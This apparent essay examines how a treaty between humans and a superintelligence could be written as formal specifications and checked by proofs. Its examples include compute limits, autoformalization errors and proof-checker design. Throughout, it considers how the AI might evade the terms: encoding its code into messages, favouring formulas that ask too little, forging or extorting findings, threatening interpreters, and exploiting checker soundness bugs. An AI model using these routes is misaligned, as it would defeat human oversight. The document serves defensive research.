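A ban on a program sending out copies of its own code is hard to state formally, because the program could encrypt the code or spread it over a million harmless-looking messages, and no formula can list every possible disguise. A limit on the total amount of output works better. If the program takes up a terabyte even after the best possible compression, and the term allows a gigabyte of output a year, sending out a full copy takes 1,000 years.

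Dalrymple and colleagues call this type of substitute conservative, meaning that it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. This one may not even be sufficient, because a few pages of instructions for training a similar system would fit easily within the limit, and people would then disagree about whether the resulting system was a copy.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests the stricter requirement of proving that the AI's answer is correct and that it is the only correct answer. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information per reply. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take 8 trillion replies. Under this requirement, the AI could only work on problems with a single right answer, which rules out most writing, design and advice.

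Truthful reporting is easy to formalize when the report concerns the program's own records. A term might require that the spending figure in each report equals the variable `total`. If the program reports that a reactor is cold, a proof can establish that the report matches the sensor, but not that the sensor is right. People might prefer to require that the AI never asserts what it believes to be false. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a similar rule for harmful advice and note that verifying it would require a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands how the system works. A report can also mislead without saying anything false, for example by describing 40 successful tests and leaving out three failures. A fixed form with a field for failures would prevent that particular omission.

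For harm, it is possible to write something that looks like a formula. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, describes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the system did nothing:

```
P( harm, if the AI acts )  ≤  P( harm, if the AI does nothing ) + 0.0001
```

This formula has no definite meaning until someone defines `harm`. Researchers have proposed formal definitions based on theories of causation, but Dalrymple and colleagues think neither harm nor causation is easy to formalize in general, and people disagree about whether someone in a borderline case has been harmed. The comparison with doing nothing is also a problem. If the AI controls a hospital's ventilators, doing nothing would kill the patients, so the formula would permit almost any harm to them.

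Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm can track it well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a system optimizes for the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If a term of the agreement limited hospital admissions, for example, an AI could comply by making hospitals harder to reach.

A ban on manipulation is even harder to state formally, because the model would have to include human minds. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. The commenter suspects that the only workable solution is to restrict the AI to tasks with provably correct and unique answers, and asks how much valuable work that would leave. In a treaty, this restriction may still be the best available replacement for a ban on manipulation, since an AI that can only give or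 withhold a predetermined answer has little room to persuade anyone.

### The dispute over the physical world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose using three components to extend proofs to physical outcomes. A world model describes the effects each of the AI's outputs would have. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in the terms of that model. A verifier then provides a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

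The critic Andrew Dickson argues that machine-checkable proofs will not produce strong guarantees against the most serious threats in the near term. Proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about the world is a proof about a simplified model of it. The gravest threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model accurately. Even with a good model, people would need very detailed data about the starting conditions. In a passage that Ammann quotes, Dickson notes that engineers had verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but no proof covered the landing itself or a transistor failure in the computer.

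Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model replaces one problem with another, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time examining threats directly.

Ammann accepts that every model is imperfect but argues that a useful one doesn't have to be exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is vague, but if the temperature does stay below 50, any conclusion that follows from the model holds. The model has to allow for everything that can happen, even if it also allows for much that can't. Such a model also needs less data about starting conditions than an exact one. Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system when they differ.

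Ammann applies this to viruses, arguing that we can guarantee a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair lets the virus in. This avoids having to predict the course of an infection, which would require an impossible simulation of the body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious rule. But it only covers infection, and a DNA sequence that codes for a poison could pass because a poison need not enter cells the way a virus does. Somebody has to list the ways a sequence can do harm, and no proof can establish that the list is complete.

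Under the 2023 manifesto by Tegmark and Omohundro, biochemical design software would need a proof that each design was safe for humans. Omohundro has since given critics a more modest account, in which a biosafety board would decide which DNA sequences to permit and the proof would only have to show that the synthesis machine refuses all others. The claim to be proved is then about a program's inputs, and the board judges the biology. The same approach would work for many treaty terms. Dalrymple and colleagues list similar candidates that need no complex specification, such as AI hardware that works only in a certain place, stops after a certain time or can be switched off remotely.

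Omohundro also points to bridges, which engineers build with justified confidence by following design rules. A proof assistant could check that a design follows those rules. However, the rules have worked for engineers who want the bridge to stand, and a designer who wanted it to fall could look for a flaw that the rules don't cover.

The same difficulty affects guarantees that allow for some error. Dickson takes the advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme, replies that they want a quantified limit on the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the model would affect such a limit. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% for ε =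 0.001 and 99.9% for ε = 0.000001.

The calculation is sound if ε accounts for what the AI will do. An estimate based on ordinary experience does not account for this, because a superintelligence could steer towards the rare situations in which the model fails.

Ammann defends the approach only for AI systems that are dangerous but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. It suits power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but is a poor fit for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Dickson and Ammann therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both would expect a proof about manipulation to fail, and a superintelligence may be more capable than the systems for which Ammann defends the approach.

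Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must operate in a world that someone can model accurately. That seems right, but the AI might be the only one with the model. Humans would need a version they could audit, and an untrusted AI is a poor source for it. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

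Events since then have settled only part of the dispute. Dickson already expected AI to become good at proving theorems, and Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem supports that expectation. Dickson's doubts concern the work that must come before a proof, modelling the world and writing the specification, where there has been no comparable success.

The largest practical test was to come from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple founded at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first plan, from 2024, was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in physical and business settings, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a system that blocks any output without the required guarantee. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had cancelled a competition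 to develop specialized AI for this work because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. The programme moved £18 million from the competition to software tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects now share £22 million for proofs about widely used software and hardware, including both systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The first-round projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes.

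ARIA cites the speed of AI progress as a reason for the change, and Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA does not cite failed physical guarantees. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, though the programme ends in late 2027. For now, its main demonstrations will concern claims about software and hardware, which are the claims Dickson thought proofs could support. The change is mild evidence for Dickson's view of what was feasible in the near term, but it is not evidence that Ammann's cautious models would fail if someone built them.

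### The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic in temporal logic

Researchers have already translated part of a treaty, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, into formulas. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) explains that German traffic law is the national version of the convention. These rules were written for human drivers, who can interpret a vague phrase, but the developers of a self-driving car need to know exactly what counts as a violation.

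Researchers have formalized traffic rules one group at a time. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) lists three German overtaking rules written in temporal logic, a set of dual-carriageway rules tested on recorded traffic, and the Convention's safe-distance rule written as an algebraic equation. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalized motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff did the same in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* for intersections with traffic lights, with signs only, and with neither.

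The safe-distance rule shows what the translation involves. The Convention requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows or stops. A formal version could look like this:

```
always ( if    car c is directly ahead in the same lane
         and   c did not cut in during the last T seconds
         then  distance to c ≥ d )

d = v·t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)
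```

Here v is the speed of the car behind, t its reaction time and a its braking rate, while u and b are the speed and braking rate of the car ahead. The equation compares where the two cars would stop, and it is valid when the car behind is at least as fast as the car ahead and brakes no harder. If both are travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a reaction time of one second gives a distance of 30 metres, and two seconds gives 60 metres. If the car behind can only brake at 6 metres per second squared and reacts in one second, the distance is about 49 metres. The Convention contains none of these figures, so the people who formalize it have to choose them.

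They also have to choose T. Without the exception for cutting in, a driver would break the rule whenever another car moved into the gap ahead. An AI treaty would need similar exceptions for violations that the other side causes, each with its own time limit.

Other phrases are harder to replace with a number. German law forbids drivers from braking hard without a compelling reason. A rate of deceleration can define "hard", but "compelling reason" needs a list of reasons, and whoever writes the list will leave some out. Rules can also conflict. The overview describes a project on overtaking rules in Queensland that dealt with this by giving some rules priority over others. A treaty would also need to rank its rules. For example, if an AI runs a chemical plant, a duty to halt within five seconds may conflict with a duty never to leave a reaction unattended.

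*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) first states the rules using abstract concepts such as "safe distance", then replaces each concept with a concrete definition and verifies that step in the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle also generated a program that monitors whether a vehicle complies. Separating the two steps would help negotiators, who could agree on the structure of a term of the agreement first and argue about the numbers afterwards.

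Traffic law is easier to formalize than a treaty with a superintelligence, for two reasons. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues could draw on German law and court decisions as well as the Convention, and judges had already partly settled what the vague words mean. A new treaty would have no such history. Drivers also don't usually search the wording for loopholes, whereas a superintelligence might find every case in which a formula permits what the parties meant to forbid. Even with precise rules, a monitor can only check what a car has done, and proving in advance that the car will always keep its distance requires a model of how other people drive.

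### Terms that depend on the other side's conduct

An agreement usually binds each side only as long as the other keeps its part. Game theory has a way for two programs to make such an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other player receives nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and receive 1.

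In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else, both receive 2. A player who submits a different program faces defection and receives at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

This deal is fragile, because one extra space in the code makes the programs different and ends the cooperation. A later version replaces the comparison with a proof. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem guarantees that this works. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the claim that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, both programs will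 find a proof of the other's cooperation and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so it can prove P, and both programs cooperate even if their code is completely different.

Humans can't take part in such a deal, because they have no source code to offer. A superintelligence could prove that it will keep its terms if the humans keep theirs, but the humans could not prove anything comparable about themselves. The AI might predict them well, but it would have no guarantee that they would keep their terms.

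The humans' conduct can still enter a formula as an input. A term could require the AI to respect its compute limit in every month for which it has received a signed confirmation that the humans have kept their part:

```
always ( if the confirmation for month m has arrived,
         operations in month m ≤ L )
```

A term that limits the AI's computation only if a condition has been confirmed is easy to prove things about, but it is a bad term. The formula is true whenever the condition is false, so an AI that blocked or delayed the confirmation could compute as much as it liked without violating the term. It would be safer to have the limit apply by default and lapse only when the AI receives a signed finding, from a body both sides accept, that the humans have broken the agreement. The AI would then have a reason to forge or extort such a finding, and the humans would have a reason to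 pressure the body not to issue one.

The humans could also have a program carry out some of their obligations. If they owe the AI a monthly allocation of electricity or computing time, the program could release it whenever it receives a valid proof of compliance, and they could let the AI inspect the code. The program could run on the secure hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose for provable contracts, though the AI would still have to trust the humans not to unplug the hardware. A program can't guarantee promises such as not building a rival system or not changing the law next year, because they depend on what millions of people decide later.

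## Writing the specification, and who writes it

After the parties have chosen their terms, someone has to write the formulas. A specification is adequate if it matches what the parties meant. No proof checker can test this, because it does not take their intentions as input. According to *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025), checking the match fully automatically appears impossible even in principle, because what people mean is not formal.

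Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrates the problem with a formula that looks like Goldbach's conjecture for odd primes:

```
intended     for every even n ≥ 6, some odd primes p and q give  p + q = n
submitted    for every even n ≥ 6, some odd primes p and q give  (p + q) − n = 0
```

In ordinary arithmetic the two lines mean the same thing. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the pair of primes 3 and 3 satisfies the submitted line for every n. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the submitted statement is true, but it isn't Goldbach's conjecture. When Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 values of n, it had the right sum only for n = 6.

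### A compute limit in successive drafts

Suppose the parties want to slow down the training of new AI models, so that people have time to study each one before a more powerful one arrives. They agree on a limit of L operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step. Here are three attempts to write the term:

```
draft 1    for every job j:               training operations in j ≤ L
draft 2    for every calendar month m:    training operations in m ≤ L
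draft 3    for every moment t:            training operations in the 30 days before t ≤ L
```

Draft 1 allows ten jobs of 0.2L each, which together use 2L. Each job can start from the model that the previous one saved, so the AI loses almost nothing by splitting the work.

Draft 2 adds up all the jobs in a month, but the AI can still use 2L in two days by using L on 31 January and L on 1 February. The draft also needs a time zone, because February begins in Tokyo while it is still 31 January in London. Legal systems don't agree on what a month is. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) reports that acts of the Council of European Communities treat a month as 30 days, while India's Supreme Court ruled that its length varies for customs purposes. Software is inconsistent too. Two years after 29 February 2004 is 28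 February 2006 in Java's date library, but 1 March 2006 in Coreutils, a standard set of command-line tools.

Under Draft 3, the AI can't exploit the end of a month, because the 30-day window can start at any moment. But it can still spend about 12L a year improving the same model, by using L every 30 days. That is acceptable if the parties want to limit the pace of training. To limit the computation behind any one model, they have to count the operations that went into it and into every model it was derived from.

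Draft 3 also leaves the first month unclear. If the agreement takes effect on 1 June, the window that ends on 2 June includes 29 days when no limit applied, so the parties need a transitional rule. Such rules can affect many cases. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) coded the Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized and compared the results with 10,901 yearly disclosures by listed companies. Adding one transitional provision raised the match rate from 83–86% to 89–90%.

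All three drafts depend on what counts as training. A definition that covers only the operations that change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would leave out other ways of improving a system. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks before its weights change according to its scores, and the attempts can take up most of the computation. A large model can also write millions of examples for another model to learn from, and a system that keeps notes and consults them later can improve without any change to its weights.

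A fourth draft could count every operation on the AI's machines, which would close these gaps but also count the AI's ordinary work. If that work needs 9L, the parties would have to set the limit at 10L, and the AI could then stop working and spend all 10L on training. The parties can't choose between these definitions by logic alone, because the better one depends on how much ordinary work they want and which kinds of improvement worry them.

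### Misstated theorems

Mathematicians have the same difficulty with much simpler statements. On the Xena blog in November 2026, Buzzard gave a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that a hasty reader might accept. In this version, a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> never equals c<sup>n</sup> for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

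This mistake is fairly harmless because the statement is false and nobody will prove it. When a formula asks for too much, the failed proof exposes the error. One that asks for too little, like Karazoupis's, is easier to prove than the correct formula, and nothing in the checking process reveals the mistake. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Lean statement can compile even if it leaves out a condition, covers the wrong range of objects or makes an empty claim. An AI that wanted more freedom than the treaty allowed would have good reason to prefer a formula that asks for too little.

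Formal code may also prove something other than the result it accompanies. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 results that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries.

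Even an expert may struggle to read a statement that rests on many definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The final statement takes up a few lines, but it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, currently needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Lean's main library.

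Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for a theorem that claims to list every group of some kind, since a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a treaty, because a mistake that weakens a ban makes compliance easier to prove.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

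In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that no AI can be completely reliable at translating mathematical text into a formal language. Their main example is a textbook that defines a number m as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but it makes sense only if m exists. If the equation is x + y = n, every n has a solution (x = n, y = 0), so there is no smallest n without a solution. Lean accepts a translation anyway, because its function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation then proves a fact about r = 1, even though the textbook's r is undefined in this case.

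The same default could ruin a treaty term. Suppose the AI may train a model only after the first day inspectors approved it, and the formula numbers the days from the start of the agreement. If inspectors have never approved the model, the set of approval days is empty and its smallest member is 0 by default. The formula then permits the training on any day after day 0.

A translator that always handled such definitions correctly would have to find out whether m exists. A machine that could solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program ever stops, could also tell whether the equation has a solution for any single n. It would still have to check infinitely many values of n to conclude that every one has a solution. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide this for all equations with nine or more unknowns, even with the answer to every halting question.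 They construct even harder problems, without upper limit, by nesting further conditions of this kind.

The theorem applies to a translator that must either faithfully translate or correctly reject every possible text. It doesn't imply that any particular text is hard to translate. Negotiators have one agreement to translate and can rewrite it as often as they like. If they can't prove that something in a sentence exists, they can strike the sentence out, much as they can refuse a program that comes without a proof. They could also write "if m exists, then ...", which doesn't require them to decide whether m exists. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably not accept this as a faithful translation of the textbook, but a treaty can adopt the conditional version as its text.

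Their practical examples mostly concern proofs rather than statements. For example, an estimate in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations uses four extra derivatives, while the nearest Lean version needs five. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean code does not verify its written argument. This hardly matters for a treaty, because the humans need a valid formal proof of the right statement but don't need it to be readable. The humans' risk is that the statement is mistranslated, and the theorem rules out an automatic translator that always answers and never makes a mistake.

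### Validating a specification

Before anyone looks for a proof, the parties should freeze the specification and publish a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Bastounis and colleagues describe how AI usually formalizes a proof by revising its attempt until Lean accepts it. If the AI could also revise the statement, it might well end up with one that is easier to prove but means something else. The freeze has to cover every definition that the specification imports. Otherwise, whoever maintains the library that defines `training` could change what the agreement means without changing its text.

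The parties can then list consequences that should follow from any adequate version and ask for proofs of them, which the superintelligence can supply. For example, splitting a job into smaller ones should never turn a violation into compliance, and the total for any two consecutive days should never exceed L. Draft 1 fails the splitting test and draft 2 fails the two-day test.

They should also write cases that the term must forbid, such as using the full limit on both 31 January and 1 February, and some that it must allow. A single case, n = 20, exposes the error in Karazoupis's formula. The cases should come from people who didn't write the formula, since an author may build the same misreading into both. Bae warns that testing legal code against the tester's own reading of the law can overstate how well the code works.

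In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had AI turn US tax forms into code. The best model was only 66% accurate by itself. After their system repaired the code using tax returns that people had written, the repaired code got every entry right on 51 further returns. This is encouraging, but a new treaty would have no past cases to use for repairs.

Another check is whether the formula forbids anything at all. A negotiator might express the compute limit as "the remaining allowance is never negative":

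```
L − used ≥ 0
```

A term might say that an AI's resource limit minus the amount it has used must be at least 0. With Lean's natural numbers, this is always true, because the subtraction gives 0 even when the AI has exceeded its limit. Every program would comply, and the proof would take one line. To catch this mistake, the parties can insist on seeing one record that breaks the term and one that satisfies it.

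Somebody who has not seen the original wording should also translate the formula back into plain language, so that the negotiators can compare the two texts. Variable names can spoil this test, because a reader who sees `training_operations` will probably write "training operations" whatever the definition counts. Replacing the names with neutral ones, like `x1`, forces the reader to look at the definitions. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a back-translation may be unfaithful too, so a match is only evidence that the formula is faithful to the original. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) describes a way to write specifications in English that a proof assistant translates itself. This reduces, but does not eliminate, the need to trust whoever formalizes the requirements.

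Finally, rival teams can draft the term independently. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models formalize ten provisions of EU law. For each pair of versions, a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a formula) looked for cases where the two gave different results, and another model turned selected cases into short stories that a lawyer could judge. Even versions with very similar structures gave different results in many cases. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race for law enforcement, a question on which legal commentators also disagree.

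A similar search on drafts 2 and 3 would find the case of 31 January without anyone having to think of it. But the comparison finds only disagreements, so it will miss a mistake that all the teams make. The teams also need a shared vocabulary. Bae cites research in which legally trained people coded the Australian Copyright Act and produced different versions unless they had first agreed on key terms.

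### Catala and the coding of statutes

The best evidence on how legal text becomes code comes from Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed with the help of lawyers. Statutes usually state a general rule and then modify it. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts the profit on the sale of a home, then limits the exemption to $250,000, then raises the limit to $500,000 for certain couples. Catala lets programmers keep this order and put each paragraph of the law next to its code. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict. This check would suit a compute limit with one exception for emergencies and another for safety research.

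Merigoux and colleagues found that in French agencies, lawyers write a detailed description of the law and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute again. The descriptions are so often unclear that programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* identifies three kinds of small, unnoticed decisions that developers make when they code the law: they leave things imprecise, simplify them or make them invisible.

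With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of Section 121. The group also coded the whole French family benefits calculation, in about 1,500 lines including the text of the law. When the group compared its program with OpenFisca, an existing one for the same benefits, it found that OpenFisca had missed an exception for one-child families in overseas territories. Monat and colleagues later built a tool to flag any result that depends on how a program rounds dates, and it found several ambiguities in a Catala version of the housing benefits.

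Reading the code is harder than helping to write it. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students part of Section 121 in Catala, with a ≤ deliberately changed to ≥. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of them spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging for people with two hours of training, but it is a warning for a treaty, because most of those ready to certify the code had missed the error. Experienced lawyers who knew the statute would presumably do better, though their opponent would hide errors more carefully.

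Catala was made for laws that already describe a calculation, such as those on taxes and benefits, so it suits a compute limit much better than a ban on manipulation.

### Who should write it

| Author | Who could slip something in | Who could notice | Whose consent the text carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human negotiators with formal-methods experts | An expert whom the AI or a government has influenced | Rival human teams; the AI, if it chooses to speak up | The humans'; the AI's once it signs |
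| A standards body | Companies or states with seats on its committees | Outside experts, if drafts are public | Its members'; both parties must still adopt it |
| The superintelligence | The superintelligence | People, if the text is short and they test it well | The AI's; the humans' only as far as they understand it |
| A weaker AI | Its developers, or the superintelligence if it can influence the weaker AI | People and other AI systems | Nobody's until the parties adopt it |
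| Both sides jointly | Either side | The other side, though the AI would notice far more | Both sides' |

Letting the superintelligence write the specification seems to bring back the original problem, because humans would have to trust a formula it wrote. If "do not crash this aircraft into a building" becomes thousands of lines of mathematics, humans are no better off than they were with the code.

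One reply is that a specification is much shorter than a program or a proof. Miranda argues that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof, and that people only need to understand the statement, definitions and assumptions. That may hold for the compute limit, which fits on a page, but the simple groups already need 5,600 lines of definitions.

People can also put the AI's text through all the tests above, keeping the test cases secret until the text is frozen. This would catch many tricks. But a superintelligence may well guess what people will test and write a formula that fails only on cases they don't test.

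A stronger reply is to have people write a simple version of the term and let the AI write a detailed one, with a proof that any program that satisfies the detailed version also satisfies the simple one. People then don't have to read the AI's version, which in effect becomes part of the proof, and only the simple version needs to be adequate. This works well for terms that people can state themselves, but it doesn't answer the objection for terms they can't.

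Many people in the field would still have humans write the specification. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), the mathematician Johan Commelin writes that even if AI does the proofs, "we still want to do the statement by hand".

A weaker AI might be easier to trust, but it also makes mistakes. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested how well eight models could judge whether formal translations were faithful. In 85 cases, information needed for the judgment had been deliberately withheld. The best model recognized this in only 28.2% of them, and the models often gave a definite verdict anyway. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported that 56% of the statements in one book were done, but a Lean user quoted by Bastounis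 and colleagues looked through it and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. A weaker AI is therefore more useful for suggesting test cases than for approving a text.

A standards body brings experience and public scrutiny, but it is slow, and neither party has to accept its wording. It could be more useful by defining terms that many agreements share, such as `operation` and `training`. That would also make it an attractive target for anyone who wanted to weaken all those agreements at once.

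People should probably write the specification jointly with the superintelligence, with people drafting the text and the AI commenting on it. If the AI claims that a draft has a gap, it can give a concrete case for people to confirm. But it has good reason to report gaps that would hurt it and keep quiet about those that would help it, so its silence is no evidence that a draft is sound. People would have to find the remaining gaps through rival teams and their own tests. Joint drafting also makes it harder for either side to complain later that it never agreed to the specification.

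### Deliberate ambiguity, interpretation and amendment

Diplomats sometimes leave a phrase vague on purpose, because they can agree on the words but not on their meaning. After the 1967 war, the UN Security Council called for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". In the English text, it is unclear whether this means all the territories, so the resolution could pass without either side giving way. Many readers take the French version, with *des territoires*, to mean all of them.

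*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that one sentence can have several faithful formal translations. A specification has to contain one of them, so the parties have to choose. If they can't agree on whether generating examples for another model counts as training, they can handle the disagreement in three ways.

- They can leave the disputed part out of the formal text and look for other safeguards.
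- They can adopt every reading at once, so that the AI has to comply with all of them. This is always possible for terms that only forbid things, but the AI may not accept so strict a deal.
- They can leave the question open in the formula and have somebody answer it case by case.

*Machina Pauliana* (2026) uses the last approach for a rule of Dutch insolvency law. People wrote the rule's structure in Catala, and a language model supplies only the inputs, based on past court decisions. In a treaty, a panel that both sides accept could supply the inputs. The proof would then show that the AI follows the panel's answers, and everything else would depend on the panel.

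The parties also have to decide which text prevails if the formula and the plain-language version differ. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words in light of the treaty's purpose, and versions in different languages normally have equal authority. A formal text could count as another language version. If it prevailed over the others, the AI could use every loophole it found in the formula without being in breach. If the plain-language text prevailed, the AI could satisfy the formula and still be in breach, so it could not prove in advance that it was complying.

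A fair compromise would be to let the plain text decide disputes, but only for the future. When the interpreters find that the formula permits something the plain text forbids, the parties correct the formula, and the AI faces no penalty for what it did before the correction. Until then, the humans would bear the harm from any loophole, so this compromise works better for a compute limit than for a term whose first violation could be catastrophic. For such a term, the AI should have to ask before doing anything the formula allows but the plain text might forbid.

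Whoever interprets the text has nearly as much power as those who can amend it, since a ruling on what counts as training can double or halve the limit. The treaty should therefore name one body to have the final say. Bae describes a tax dispute in Korea where it was unclear who had it. The Supreme Court held that an old transitional clause had survived a complete revision of the tax law, and the Constitutional Court then found that reading unconstitutional. The interpreters of an AI treaty would also need protection from the AI, which could try to persuade, bribe or threaten them. If they fail to rule in time, the stricter reading should apply, so that the AI gains nothing by delaying them.

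Amendments should require both sides to sign a checksum of the new text and its imported definitions. Before they sign, a solver could list cases where the old and new versions give different answers, as Vernie and Grabmair do for rival drafts. This would make it harder for either side to present a change in the rules as just simpler wording.

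## Choosing a proof checker that a stronger prover cannot deceive

Once both sides have signed a specification, the humans need a program that checks the AI's proofs against it. If that program has a soundness bug, it may accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof could ruin the agreement, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. If the checker accepted a proof of 0 = 1, the AI could use it to "prove" that it keeps every term of the agreement.

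Mathematicians rarely come across soundness bugs, since someone trying to prove a true theorem has no use for one. A superintelligence that wanted to cheat would search the checker's code for them. Humans therefore need a checker that withstands deliberate attack, but most proof assistants began as tools for people who wanted correct proofs.

### Keeping the proof or only the theorem

The de Bruijn criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began building one of the first computer systems for checking mathematics in the late 1960s. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson quotes a definition by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, under which a proof assistant satisfies the criterion if a small program can check its proofs independently. Someone who distrusts both the proof and the proof assistant can then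 write their own checker, provided the assistant stores the complete low-level proof, called a proof object.

The main alternative arose from a shortage of memory. In 1972, Robin Milner's proof assistant, Stanford LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), ran on a computer that could address little more than a megabyte, and proof objects were filling it up. In the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept the theorems but discarded the steps of their proofs to make room for later ones.

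Under the LCF design, a theorem is a value of a protected data type, and only the axioms and rules of the logic can create such values. One rule, for example, takes the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and returns the theorem "B". The rest of the program can call these rules in any order, but even if it has bugs, it can't produce a theorem any other way. HOL Light and Isabelle both use this design.

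Paulson accepts that a sceptic has to trust the kernel of an LCF system, since no certificate remains for another program to check. This is a serious drawback for a treaty, because the AI would have to send a script for the humans to run inside their own proof assistant, where its code would share a process with the kernel that checks the proof. A proof object, by contrast, is only data, so the humans can examine it with any checker they like, on a machine that has never run the AI's code.

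Paulson also imagines a contractor who cuts corners while verifying an operating system, then hides this by tampering with how the proof assistant displays formulas. Guarding against this would mean building the proof assistant with all the methods of security engineering. That struck Paulson as paranoid in 2022, but it is an ordinary precaution if the contractor is a superintelligence.

### How small a checker can be

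| Checker or kernel | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Metamath checker in Python | About 300 |
| HOL Light | 700 |
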